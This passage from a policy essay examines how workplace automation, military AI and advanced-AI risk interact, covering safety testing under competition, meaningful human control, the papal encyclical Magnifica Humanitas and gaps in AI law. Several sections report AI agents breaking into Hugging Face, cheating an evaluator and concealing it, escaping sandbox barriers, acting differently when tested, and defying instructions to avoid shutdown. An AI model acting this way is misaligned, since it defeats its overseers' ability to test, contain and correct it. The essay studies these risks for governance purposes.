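Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 100 officers, each with a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If they are replaced by 100 copies of one model that has the same 95% chance of obeying, and all the copies respond alike, the chance is 95%. These figures are invented, and real officers influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller. But even a model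 as likely to refuse as a person would give less protection against a coup than many people who can each refuse separately.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that human disobedience has helped avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI that controls dangerous weapons can leave room for it. It suggests that if a system is too dangerous to allow any disobedience, perhaps nobody should build it. Human control in this sense includes other people's ability to stop a commander as well as the commander's ability to direct a weapon. But a government may feel that it can't keep so many people involved. The paper also notes that declining to adopt a superior AI system can look irresponsible to national security leaders.

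### Competition and testing

OpenAI's GPT-4 went through six months of safety testing before its release in 2023. Two years later, testers had only days to examine o3, a newer and more capable model. The Financial Times reported this in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

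Testing takes time, and whoever releases a product or fields a weapon first gains an advantage. A developer that expects a rival to go first therefore has a reason to test less, which leaves more faults in the system. When offices, armies and AI researchers use the same model, a single missed fault can affect all three.

Competition can lead a company to skip safety testing it would otherwise do. Suppose that another month of testing would lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. That month would be worth $1 billion to society, but only $100 million to a company that would have to pay a tenth of the damage. With no rival, the company would lose $50 million in sales by waiting, so it would do the testing. But if a rival were about to release a similar model, waiting would cost the company $200 million, and it would release its model without the extra month of testing.

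Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which omits the pledge, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

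Military competition adds to the pressure. In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" it wanted to eliminate, along with slow contracting and obstacles to sharing data. It ordered officials to get the newest AI models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A new board could waive any requirement that wasn't in a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying "we are blowing up these barriers".

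Because the memo doesn't define "alignment", its passage on testing is better evidence than its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI safety researcher would read that statement as accepting AI systems that don't do what people intend, but "alignment" may also mean agreement among the department's many offices.

Events in 2026 suggest that some industry insiders, cited in Mills (2026), *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, are too pessimistic in saying that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes two directives that President Trump issued in June. One set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before their release. The other still called for rapid adoption by the military and intelligence agencies, but required "rigorous"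 measures, including testing and evaluation, which the January memo had treated as an obstacle. Klare attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their restrictions.

OpenAI also paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Kahn reports. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had a shared set of safety standards. But within weeks of the break-in, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework.

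The most serious objection is that competition can also reward safety. A bank won't pay for an assistant that leaks its customers' data, and an army doesn't want a drone that attacks its own side. Shorter testing isn't always worse, since automated tests can cover more cases in less time. And if a careful company pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead, which could leave everyone worse off.

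These points limit the argument without refuting it. Buyers can punish faults they notice, such as leaks and crashes, but may not notice a hidden tendency to deceive evaluators until it causes serious harm. Some people who spoke about o3 said testing had become less thorough as well as shorter. The worry about pausing alone supports the claim that competition discourages caution. It also suggests that rules covering all developers would work better than individual promises, although any worldwide rule would have to include the United States and China.

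### How large the spillovers are

Even if all three links are real, they don't automatically justify joint governance, because coordination takes time and money, and each ministry may have to give up something it wants. An invented example shows when joint governance would be worthwhile.

A labour ministry must choose between measures A and B, and a defence ministry between C and D. The numbers are all in the same unit. A spillover is a measure's effect on risks that the ministry isn't responsible for.

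| Ministry | Measure | Own benefit | Spillover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | A: payments to people who lose their jobs | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Labour | B: paid jobs checking and overruling AI systems | 8 | +5 | 13 |
| Defence | C: new AI models in service within a month | 12 | −6 | 6 |
| Defence | D: the same models after full testing | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If each ministry considers only its own benefit, they choose A and C, for a total of 16. If they count the spillovers, they choose B and D, for a total of 22. Coordination therefore raises the total by 6, and it is worthwhile only if coordinating uses up less than 6.

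If the spillovers are half as large, B is worth 10.5 in total and C is worth 9, the same as D. The separate choices give 19 and the best joint choice gives 19.5, so the gain falls to 0.5. Halving the spillovers removes more than 90% of the gain because the ministries still give up just as much of their own benefit when they switch. If the spillovers are 40% of their original size or less, choosing jointly gains nothing.

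Overestimating the spillovers would do harm. If they were zero and the ministries still chose B and D, the total would be 17 instead of the 22 from A and C. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that state payments make citizens more dependent on the state, A also has a negative spillover. If that spillover were −2, the separate choices would total only 14, and coordination would gain 8.

The example assumes that someone can measure a secure job and a military advantage on one scale, which is a political judgement. It also assumes that the ministries know the spillovers. Nobody does, so the case for integration depends mainly on how large they turn out to be.

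More is known about how competition affects testing than about the other links. Company policies, government orders and reports from testers all show that pressure to move fast can reduce caution, and the events of June and September 2026 show that it doesn't always. But no one has estimated how many failures longer tests would have prevented. People even disagree about whether haste raises or lowers risk. Pachocki, despite his hope for slowdowns, thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. If he is right, some haste could lower the danger.

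Much less is known about automation and bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. Such figures would show whether companies are becoming less dependent on people. Researchers would have to study separately whether governments then listen to people less, perhaps by comparing regions where automation has spread at different speeds.

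Automating force may barely raise other risks while armies still depend on millions of people, then raise them sharply once a small group can manage without those people. Past coups can't show where that point is, because they all needed people. A government could at least count how many people would have to cooperate before its forces could be used against the public, and check whether that number falls each time it automates another task.

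## Human control, responsibility and dignity as common standards

Nobody has measured how strongly automation, weapons and advanced AI affect one another. A shared moral standard could still connect the three debates, because a labour inspector, an arms negotiator and an AI safety researcher could each apply it without that measurement. One candidate is human control, which means that identifiable people can direct, correct and stop a system and answer for what it does. Another is human dignity, which Pope Leo XIV applied in May 2026 to work, war and the power of AI companies.

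### The responsibility gap

Much of the demand for human control comes from the difficulty of assigning blame when a machine that learns causes harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out that we normally hold people responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually do both, because it does what it was designed to do. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways its maker couldn't have predicted and its owner couldn't have stopped. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

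In a 2007 paper on armed robots, Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong target, and the more it learns by itself, the less they determine its choices. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but didn't choose whom it bombed. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each wrongful death.

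Liability law deals with part of the problem. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody expected, and a legislature can make a company pay for harm caused by its software in the same way. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains that some kinds of liability require only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A victim can therefore be compensated even if nobody is guilty. Compensation may satisfy someone whose loan application a program wrongly refused, particularly if the lender also corrects the decision, but it is unlikely to satisfy the family of someone killed by a weapon in error.

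### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" became a popular demand in the weapons debate before anyone had said precisely what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions, both of them necessary:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

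They took the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a correct answer counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. It relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

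Tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver who is too drunk to control the car is still responsible for the crash, because they chose to drink beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person to everyone who designs, buys and operates a system. But a single person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody has bad intentions.

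This account doesn't require a person to approve every action. A commander could stay in control by using a weapon only where it behaves as intended, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough. Control also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because he is in control of it.

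Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected their account to work outside the armed forces, and sketched how it would apply to self-driving cars. The three invented cases below test their account on automation, weapons and AI research.

### An automated dismissal

A warehouse uses software that counts how many parcels each worker packs per hour. Every month it drafts dismissal notices for the slowest 5%. One of them goes to a worker who was slow because her conveyor belt was broken for a week.

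The software would have drafted the same notice if she had been lazy, so it doesn't distinguish a lazy worker from a broken belt. It makes the same kind of mistake as the wolf classifier. But the company could reply that it wanted to get rid of the slowest workers whatever the cause. If so, the software tracks the company's reasons perfectly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count, and admit that people who accept their definition may still disagree about whether a system meets it. In war, humanitarian law settles much of this, at least in principle. Employment law varies far more from place to place. A French employer needs a real and serious reason to dismiss someone, while a Texan employer can usually do so for almost any reason. The same software could therefore pass the tracking test in Texas and fail it in France.

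Tracing could also fail. Suppose a personnel manager has to approve 300 notices in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. She assumes that the software company tested its product for fairness, but under its contract the customer makes all final decisions. The gap between them resembles the one between the programmers and the commander, but it is easier to close because a court can order the employer to compensate or reinstate the worker.

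Now suppose the directors replace all 2,000 packers with robots. They have read the studies, know what the robots can do, and publicly take responsibility. Both conditions are met, and 2,000 people are out of work. Human control is a useful standard for automated decisions about people, but it barely helps answer the larger question of what society owes people who lose their jobs because someone chose to automate them.

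### An AI-recommended strike

An AI system recommends a building as a target because it was a command post two years ago, but the building is now a clinic. An analyst must approve the recommendation before anyone attacks.

The system alone fails the tracking test, since it would have recommended the building either way. The analyst can make up for this only if she would reject the clinic and approve a real command post. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An analyst who has time to check might catch 80% of them and let 10 through, while one who doesn't might catch 10% and let 45 through, even though both count as a "human in the loop". An army could find out which kind of analyst it has by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many the analyst approves.

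The time each person had to check a target would be more informative than the overall pace of attacks. If one team had checked all of the roughly 1,000 targets hit on the first day of the Iran war, it would have had 86 seconds for each, and its approval would have been close to a reflex. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each.

*Controlling Command*, an article on the ethics of military AI, proposes authorizing systems for combat if they give clear, explainable reasoning for their actions. It also warns that an illusion of precision can hide moral disengagement. Explanations would help the analyst if she had time to read them. But a fluent explanation for a wrong target might make her more likely to approve it, so an army would have to test the explanations too.

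When people have to approve decisions too quickly to judge them, responsibility traces back to whoever set the pace. An officer who gave analysts ten seconds per target, knowing that this was too short, is responsible in the same way as the drunk driver. The analyst is more convenient to blame because her name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the analyst's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

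A gap could still open if the officer sincerely believed exaggerated claims about the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes how accurate the weapon is, whether civilians may be nearby, whether the enemy could hack it, and whether staff could switch it off immediately. Few generals could keep up with all this if the armed forces received new models within 30 days of release, as the Pentagon ordered in January.

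The standard applies fairly well to both the warehouse and the war. Planted errors would also show whether the personnel manager reads the notices she approves. But the packer can appeal and get her job back, while the patients in the clinic have no such remedy, so an army should have to meet a much stricter threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for such differences, and would expect a hospital robot, for example, to be more responsive to a person's distress than one in a shop.

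### A research agent that nobody can follow

An AI company lets an agent work over a weekend on the code that will train its next model. By Monday the agent has run 400 experiments, rewritten much of the code and produced a two-page summary. The supervisors can check some results without understanding how the agent got them, for instance by timing the new code. But they can't check this way whether the next model will have a goal it conceals.

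Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. The warehouse software is easy to test, because someone can give it the records of a worker with a broken conveyor belt and see what it does. An agent that recognises tests might pass all of them and behave differently afterwards. It would be tracking whether anyone was watching, as the classifier tracked snow. This concern has some basis, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

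The tracing condition also fails if nobody can understand what the agent can do, but someone may still be to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots must check, before relying on an automated cockpit, that it will allow them to do their duty. A pilot who skips the check and later can't prevent a collision is responsible because of that earlier failure. A research director who starts an agent knowing that nobody can follow its work is arguably responsible in the same way.

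So in this case responsibility and control are separate problems, because everyone may know exactly whom to blame while nobody can correct the system. Knowing whom to blame helps somewhat after a data breach, but not after a catastrophe. In the weapons debate, people usually discuss responsibility and control as one problem, because the lack of control is what leaves nobody to blame.

One objection is that people already depend on experts whose work they can't follow, as most patients do with their surgeons. But other surgeons can review an operation, and a careless surgeon can lose the right to practise. The company could have other AI systems review the agent's work, which may be the only practical way to check so much of it, but reviewers with similar training may miss the same errors.

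Another option is to restrict where the agent works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could remain under control if it had its own lane. Similarly, a company could confine an agent to computers from which its mistakes can't spread, and keep the old code so that people can undo any change. This helps only if the agent can't get past the barriers, and OpenAI's agents got past theirs. For AI research, the most important judgement is therefore the one people make before the work starts, about whether to delegate it.

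### The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*

Some people object to autonomous weapons even if someone is fully in control and accepts the blame. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, for example, has argued that it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies, however good the machine is. Tracking and tracing can't account for this objection, because it is about which decisions people should never delegate.

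*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of AI that starts from that kind of objection. It is an encyclical, one of the highest forms of Catholic teaching, and Leo addressed it to everyone, not only Catholics. He dated it 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers. The 42,300-word text covers automation in chapter four and weapons in chapter five. Its basic premise is that all people have equal dignity because God created each of them in his own image.

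Paragraphs 102 to 105 of Pope Leo's encyclical deal with decisions that people delegate to AI. In the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), Maryann Cusimano Love reports Leo's view that no technology is neutral, since everyone who helps to "devise, finance, regulate and use it" shapes its character. This covers more people than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's chain of designers and users. An investor who pressed for an early release and an official who waived a test would both share responsibility. However, when more people share responsibility, each can more easily blame someone else.

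Paragraph 107 is about alignment decided by only a few people. Leo sides here with the AI ethics researchers, who ask whose values a system serves. His concern also addresses a gap in the idea of tracking, which doesn't specify whose reasons count. A robot army that perfectly tracked a dictator's reasons would be more dangerous than one that sometimes failed to.

Leo's most quoted demand is that AI "needs to be disarmed". In paragraph 110 this means ending the logic of armed competition. When he presented the encyclical on 25 May, he compared this disarmament to nuclear disarmament and said that AI must stop being "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". The demand therefore applies to companies as well as armies, and it fits the evidence that competition shortens safety testing. The nuclear comparison is loose, however, because anyone with a copy of a model can make another, which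 makes models harder for inspectors to count than warheads.

Chapter four has sections on the value of work and on unemployment. Catholic teaching has long treated work as more than a source of income. John Paul II wrote in 1981 that work is for the person, not the person for work. On this view, even generous monthly payments can't fully make up for mass unemployment. This gives the 2,000 packers grounds for complaint that the standard of human control doesn't, because the directors could understand everything they were doing and still treat their workers as a cost to remove. But this view doesn't settle how many jobs to save, or at what price, since a hospital that kept every clerk might have to employ fewer nurses.

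Paragraphs 197 to 200 contain the criteria for weapons. *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) quotes the strictest, which forbids leaving "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to AI systems. This plainly rules out a drone that chooses people to kill, but would probably allow a system that shoots down unmanned rockets. A system that only recommends targets is harder to classify. It meets the criterion if analysts really decide, but not if they approve every recommendation within ten seconds, because they have then entrusted a lethal decision to a machine.

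In paragraph 209, Leo warns against looking only at one's own sector. An official who took this seriously would ask how a decision about weapons affects workers, and vice versa. The official couldn't learn from the warning how large these effects are.

### Extinction and loss of control

The encyclical's detailed table of contents lists unemployment, slavery, war and weapons, but not human extinction or loss of control over AI. The nearest entry is a section on transhumanism and posthumanism, movements that hope to improve human beings with technology or to go beyond them. According to Love, Leo disputes a vision held by some AI leaders, such as Elon Musk, in which humanity is just a small piece of code that starts up something greater.

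That dispute matters for long-term risk. Someone who values only intelligence might not mind if cleverer machines replaced humanity, but someone who thinks all people have equal dignity, whatever their abilities, has to regard that as a catastrophe. Leo's framework therefore gives a reason to prevent human extinction, but it can't establish how likely extinction is or which safety measures would reduce the risk.

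Leo's rule on weapons may also be useful for AI research, because it covers decisions that are lethal "or otherwise irreversible", and some research decisions are irreversible without killing anyone. A company can't recall a model once strangers have downloaded it. An AI agent that could copy itself to outside computers, or change its successor's goals unnoticed, might also do something that people couldn't undo. Applying the rule to research extends it beyond the context Leo wrote it for. But it would give AI companies a fairly clear test for which decisions not to delegate, and it would treat most dismissals of workers more leniently than military strikes, which seems right.

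People worried about catastrophes have already used the encyclical. A participant writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a meeting in Rome that took *Magnifica Humanitas* as its touchstone and produced a declaration by Nobel laureates. Participants discussed nuclear weapons and the threats AI poses to humanity, both in general and in war. They also discussed the possibility that AI could help prevent nuclear war by improving human decisions, a more hopeful view of military AI than the encyclical's.

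### A Catholic defence of military AI

Craig Albert, a Catholic professor of security studies, shares Leo's concern for dignity but argues that democracies must be prepared to use AI in war to protect that dignity. He says they should therefore keep developing military AI, but with much stronger guardrails.

Albert also disagrees with Leo about just war theory. The theory permits war as a last resort, when a proper authority defends its people against grave and certain aggression, has a serious prospect of success and won't cause greater evils than it prevents. Leo writes in paragraph 192 that the theory is "now outdated", though he keeps a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". Albert takes him to mean that modern diplomacy and communication should have made war unnecessary, and doubts that they have. Catholics also disagree about what Leo meant, and Winright (2026) is titled *Did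 Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* In practice the dispute may be narrower than "outdated" suggests, since a country resisting an invasion could appeal to either just war theory or the right to self-defence that Leo keeps.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, makes a related argument about "dirty hands", the philosopher Michael Walzer's term for the guilt that remains when someone does wrong to prevent a greater evil. If a commander knows of a rigorously constrained AI system that is more precise than the usual human process, but avoids it because it is less proven, and more civilians die, the commander's hands may be dirty too. People therefore have to answer for refusing to use AI, just as they do for using it.

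Avoiding military AI is not always the innocent option, because a system could flag a clinic on a target list. Leo comes close to the opposite view when he writes that AI "can only bring about conflict more quickly and render it more impersonal", but such a system would do neither. The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) begins with Thomas Aquinas, who insisted on making distinctions before calling anything permissible or impermissible. It would help here to distinguish software that warns from software that chooses targets.

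But more precise strikes can still kill more civilians overall. If AI reduces the civilian deaths in each strike by 10%, and commanders then order twice as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 80%. Leo's worry that AI lowers the threshold for violence is about this total, which Filler's example of a single commander leaves out. Albert's argument has a similar weakness, because every government can use it. If each one arms itself with AI to protect its own people, the result is the competition that Leo wants to end.

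Albert and Leo could agree on more than it seems. Strong guardrails might include a rule that people make every lethal decision and have enough time to do it properly. Their remaining disagreement would be about how to respond to an enemy that acts faster because it doesn't follow the rule.

### Whether non-believers can accept the reasons

Leo's basic reason is religious. A theologian who signed a court brief about autonomous weapons in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave the same reason in an interview with the Catholic University of America, saying that human beings have "irreducible dignity as bearers of the image and likeness of God". An atheist can't accept this reason, but can believe in dignity for others. Immanuel Kant held that people have dignity because they can reason about how to act, and that nobody may use them merely as a means. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights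 of 1948 affirms everyone's dignity without explaining where it comes from.

David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, finds in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that the encyclical closely echoes established principles of international law. If so, a government can reach many of Leo's conclusions without his theology. The agreement is weaker evidence of common standards than it might appear, because Christian thought helped to shape international law.

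A harder objection is that dignity may add nothing. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. This seems about right for the packer with the broken conveyor belt. She wants an explanation and a chance to reply, and "respect" describes that well.

Dignity has to support a stronger claim in the case of weapons, that a machine's choice wrongs the victim even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person. Opponents often say that the machine reduces a human being to data, but an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider its victims as individuals either. So either artillery also violates dignity, or the machine's choice is wrong for another reason. One possible reason is that a soldier who sees the target can show mercy, and sometimes does. A non-believer can accept that reason, but it applies mainly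 to killing at close range and gives little ground for objecting to an automated missile launch from 500 kilometres away.

So people who don't share Leo's faith can accept most of his conclusions, though his absolute rules are harder for them to accept. A believer may hold that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences, because human life isn't ours to dispose of. Many secular people will want to know what harm following such a rule could cause.

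### Trading one risk against another

Suppose a government could spend $100 million either on retraining 10,000 clerks who have lost their jobs to software or on safety research that might reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Dignity is a reason to do both, since the clerks matter and so does everyone who might die, but it doesn't help the government choose between them. Leo and Albert both appeal to dignity but disagree about whether to build weapons, so it would be surprising if dignity could determine how to spend a budget.

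The table compares dignity with three other standards.

| Standard | What it rules out | Whether it ranks the remaining options |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Using systems that nobody understands or answers for | No |
| Dignity, in the encyclical | Leaving lethal or irreversible decisions to machines | No |
| Human rights law | Torture, arbitrary killing, discrimination | Partly |
| Expected value | Nothing in principle | Yes, if someone can supply the probabilities |

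Human rights law has ways to resolve some conflicts. It allows no exceptions to the ban on torture, but governments may restrict privacy for a legitimate purpose if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. They must also make progress towards fulfilling the right to work, as far as their resources allow. The UN Human Rights Committee stated in 2018 that the duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats. Both the clerks and the potential victims of a catastrophe can therefore make a claim. Courts, unlike an encyclical, can order a government to act, but they usually leave budgets to legislatures. They are also better at protecting a known group from a known danger, such as a village below a cracked dam, than at protecting everyone from a risk of unknown size.

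Expected-value reasoning can compare the two options, but the result depends on how much the safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. If retraining raises each clerk's lifetime earnings by $30,000, it is worth $300 million in total. If the research reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people by one in 100,000, it saves 100 lives on average. At $10 million per life, roughly the value some government agencies use, the research is worth $1 billion, far more than the retraining. If the reduction is only one in a million, the research is worth $100 million, and the retraining is worth more. Nobody knows which reduction is closer to the truth.

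Expected value also treats a dollar of income and a fraction of a life as interchangeable, and it doesn't account for who gains. A government could give extra weight to the worst off, but it would need some other basis for deciding how much.

The obvious compromise is to use dignity and rights to rule some options out, and expected value to choose among those left. Retraining and safety research are both permissible, so the government would compare them using whatever estimates it had. It would exclude any option that funded either one by selling weapons that choose their own human targets, however high that option's expected value.

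This works until keeping to the limit would lead to great harm. An air-defence system might be able to save a city only by firing at a piloted bomber before any person has time to approve. Leo's rule seems to forbid firing. Few governments would obey, and many people who care about dignity would want the city saved. But once the rule has an exception for a city, someone has to decide whether it also has one for a village or a warship, and that decision is hard to make without counting lives.

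## How legal mandates divide the field

Even if people agreed on which decisions a machine must never make, someone would need the legal authority to enforce that rule. A national parliament can pass laws on work, weapons and advanced AI. But many of the laws and international bodies that deal specifically with AI exclude military or national security uses. Other bodies discuss those uses, and most employment law predates AI and falls under a third set of institutions.

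### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 covers products from hiring software to the most capable general-purpose models. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that companies sell, or that anyone uses, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a soldier, a spy or a private contractor. The Act also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU kept the military exclusion when it amended the Act in July 2026.

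The exclusion depends on what people use a system for, not on how it works. If a program finds objects in pictures, the Act applies when customs officers use it to search luggage scans, but not when an army uses it to find tanks in satellite images. Under *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a company that sells the program for both purposes must make it comply, but the army can still use it without following the Act. If the army later lends its copy to the police for a football match, the police must make sure it complies.

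So the Act affects many products that armies buy, despite the exclusion. The harder problem is telling national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, notes that this is difficult in practice. A system that scans faces at a railway station for known terrorists could serve either purpose, so an agency that wants to avoid the Act has a reason to call it national security.

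The word "military" is broad too. When the Act was still a draft, ECNL (2022), a European legal advocacy group, complained that it was unclear whether the exclusion would cover peacekeeping and other work that doesn't involve lethal force. The final text refers to military purposes in general, so the exclusion probably covers such work.

### The Council of Europe and California

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. It also lets a country exempt activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions. A secret service that used AI to suppress an opposition party could therefore not easily rely on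 this exemption. The EU's clause has no such condition, though other human rights law still binds the governments that use it.

California's SB 53 has a less obvious exclusion in its definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out the lawful activity of the federal government. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and a catastrophe resulting from such a use might not count under this definition.

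### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325) created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise existing research without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its topics include safe AI systems, human rights and human oversight. Employment isn't named as a topic, though it would fit under AI's "social" and "economic" implications.

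The panel and the Dialogue are both "limited to the non-military domain". This phrase is in the preamble, not in the numbered paragraphs that set out their tasks, and diplomats tightened it over successive drafts. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "non-military" only described an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third draft said that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth, in July, restricted the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. This prevents the panel from examining military uses even in passing, which the third draft might have allowed.

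The panel's first major product was its preliminary report of July 2026, which it published a few days before the first Dialogue met in Geneva. The report covers seven areas:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, technical systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
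- governance and reliability.

Work comes under the economy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the two studies also looked at different groups of workers. The panel concludes that research can't yet show how AI will affect the labour market.

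The economic chapter also includes a scenario that overlaps with the worry about automation and bargaining power. In it, once AI can do more than about 80% of tasks, output rises roughly tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and workers' share of national income drops from around 60% towards zero. The panel asks what would then happen to countries that rely on taxing wages, but not whether their governments would listen to citizens less. It does warn elsewhere that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability.

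The report treats loss of control as a security issue. The panel finds that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. The report therefore covers two of the three debates, though mostly in separate chapters.

A short section on the mandate explains that the panel didn't address the third debate, about autonomous weapons, or any other military use of AI. It also left out the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where this concerns the military. These omissions weaken the parts about civilian AI too. For example, the panel warns of a "race to the bottom" between companies and between countries, but it can't examine how far armies drive that race. It can discuss AI surveillance as a threat to democracy, but not the threat from armed forces that use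 AI to replace soldiers who might refuse an order.

Bengio, the panel's co-chair, also led a separate review of the evidence, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It was written with more than 100 experts and is part of a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit in Britain. The report has sections on labour markets, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none on autonomous weapons or how armed forces use AI. It covers general-purpose AI, and many autonomous weapons run on narrower software, so it is reasonable to leave them out. But that doesn't explain why the report also omits systems such as Maven, in which a general-purpose model helped planners to rank targets.

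### The military forums

The expert group on autonomous weapons meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its task for 2024 to 2026 was to draw up elements of a possible agreement by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes long arguments about which weapons this covers.

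China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. Most countries wanted to delete it because it might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include only weapons that identify, select and attack targets, because a looser definition might cover guided missiles. Either version would exclude software that recommends a target for a person to approve.

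The group also concentrates on humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. In May 2025, 96 countries discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in New York. Many welcomed the chance to talk about human rights outside war, such as when police use these weapons, but most still wanted Geneva to remain the main forum.

Military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons have been debated less and more recently. In 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect views on these uses. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 states in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons. If so, the software that armies already use to sort targets gets less diplomatic attention than weapons that choose targets on their own.

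In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6 and another on military AI in general by 167 to 5. The United States voted against both. The second resolution set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. These resolutions don't bind governments, and neither do the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started outside the UN in 2023.

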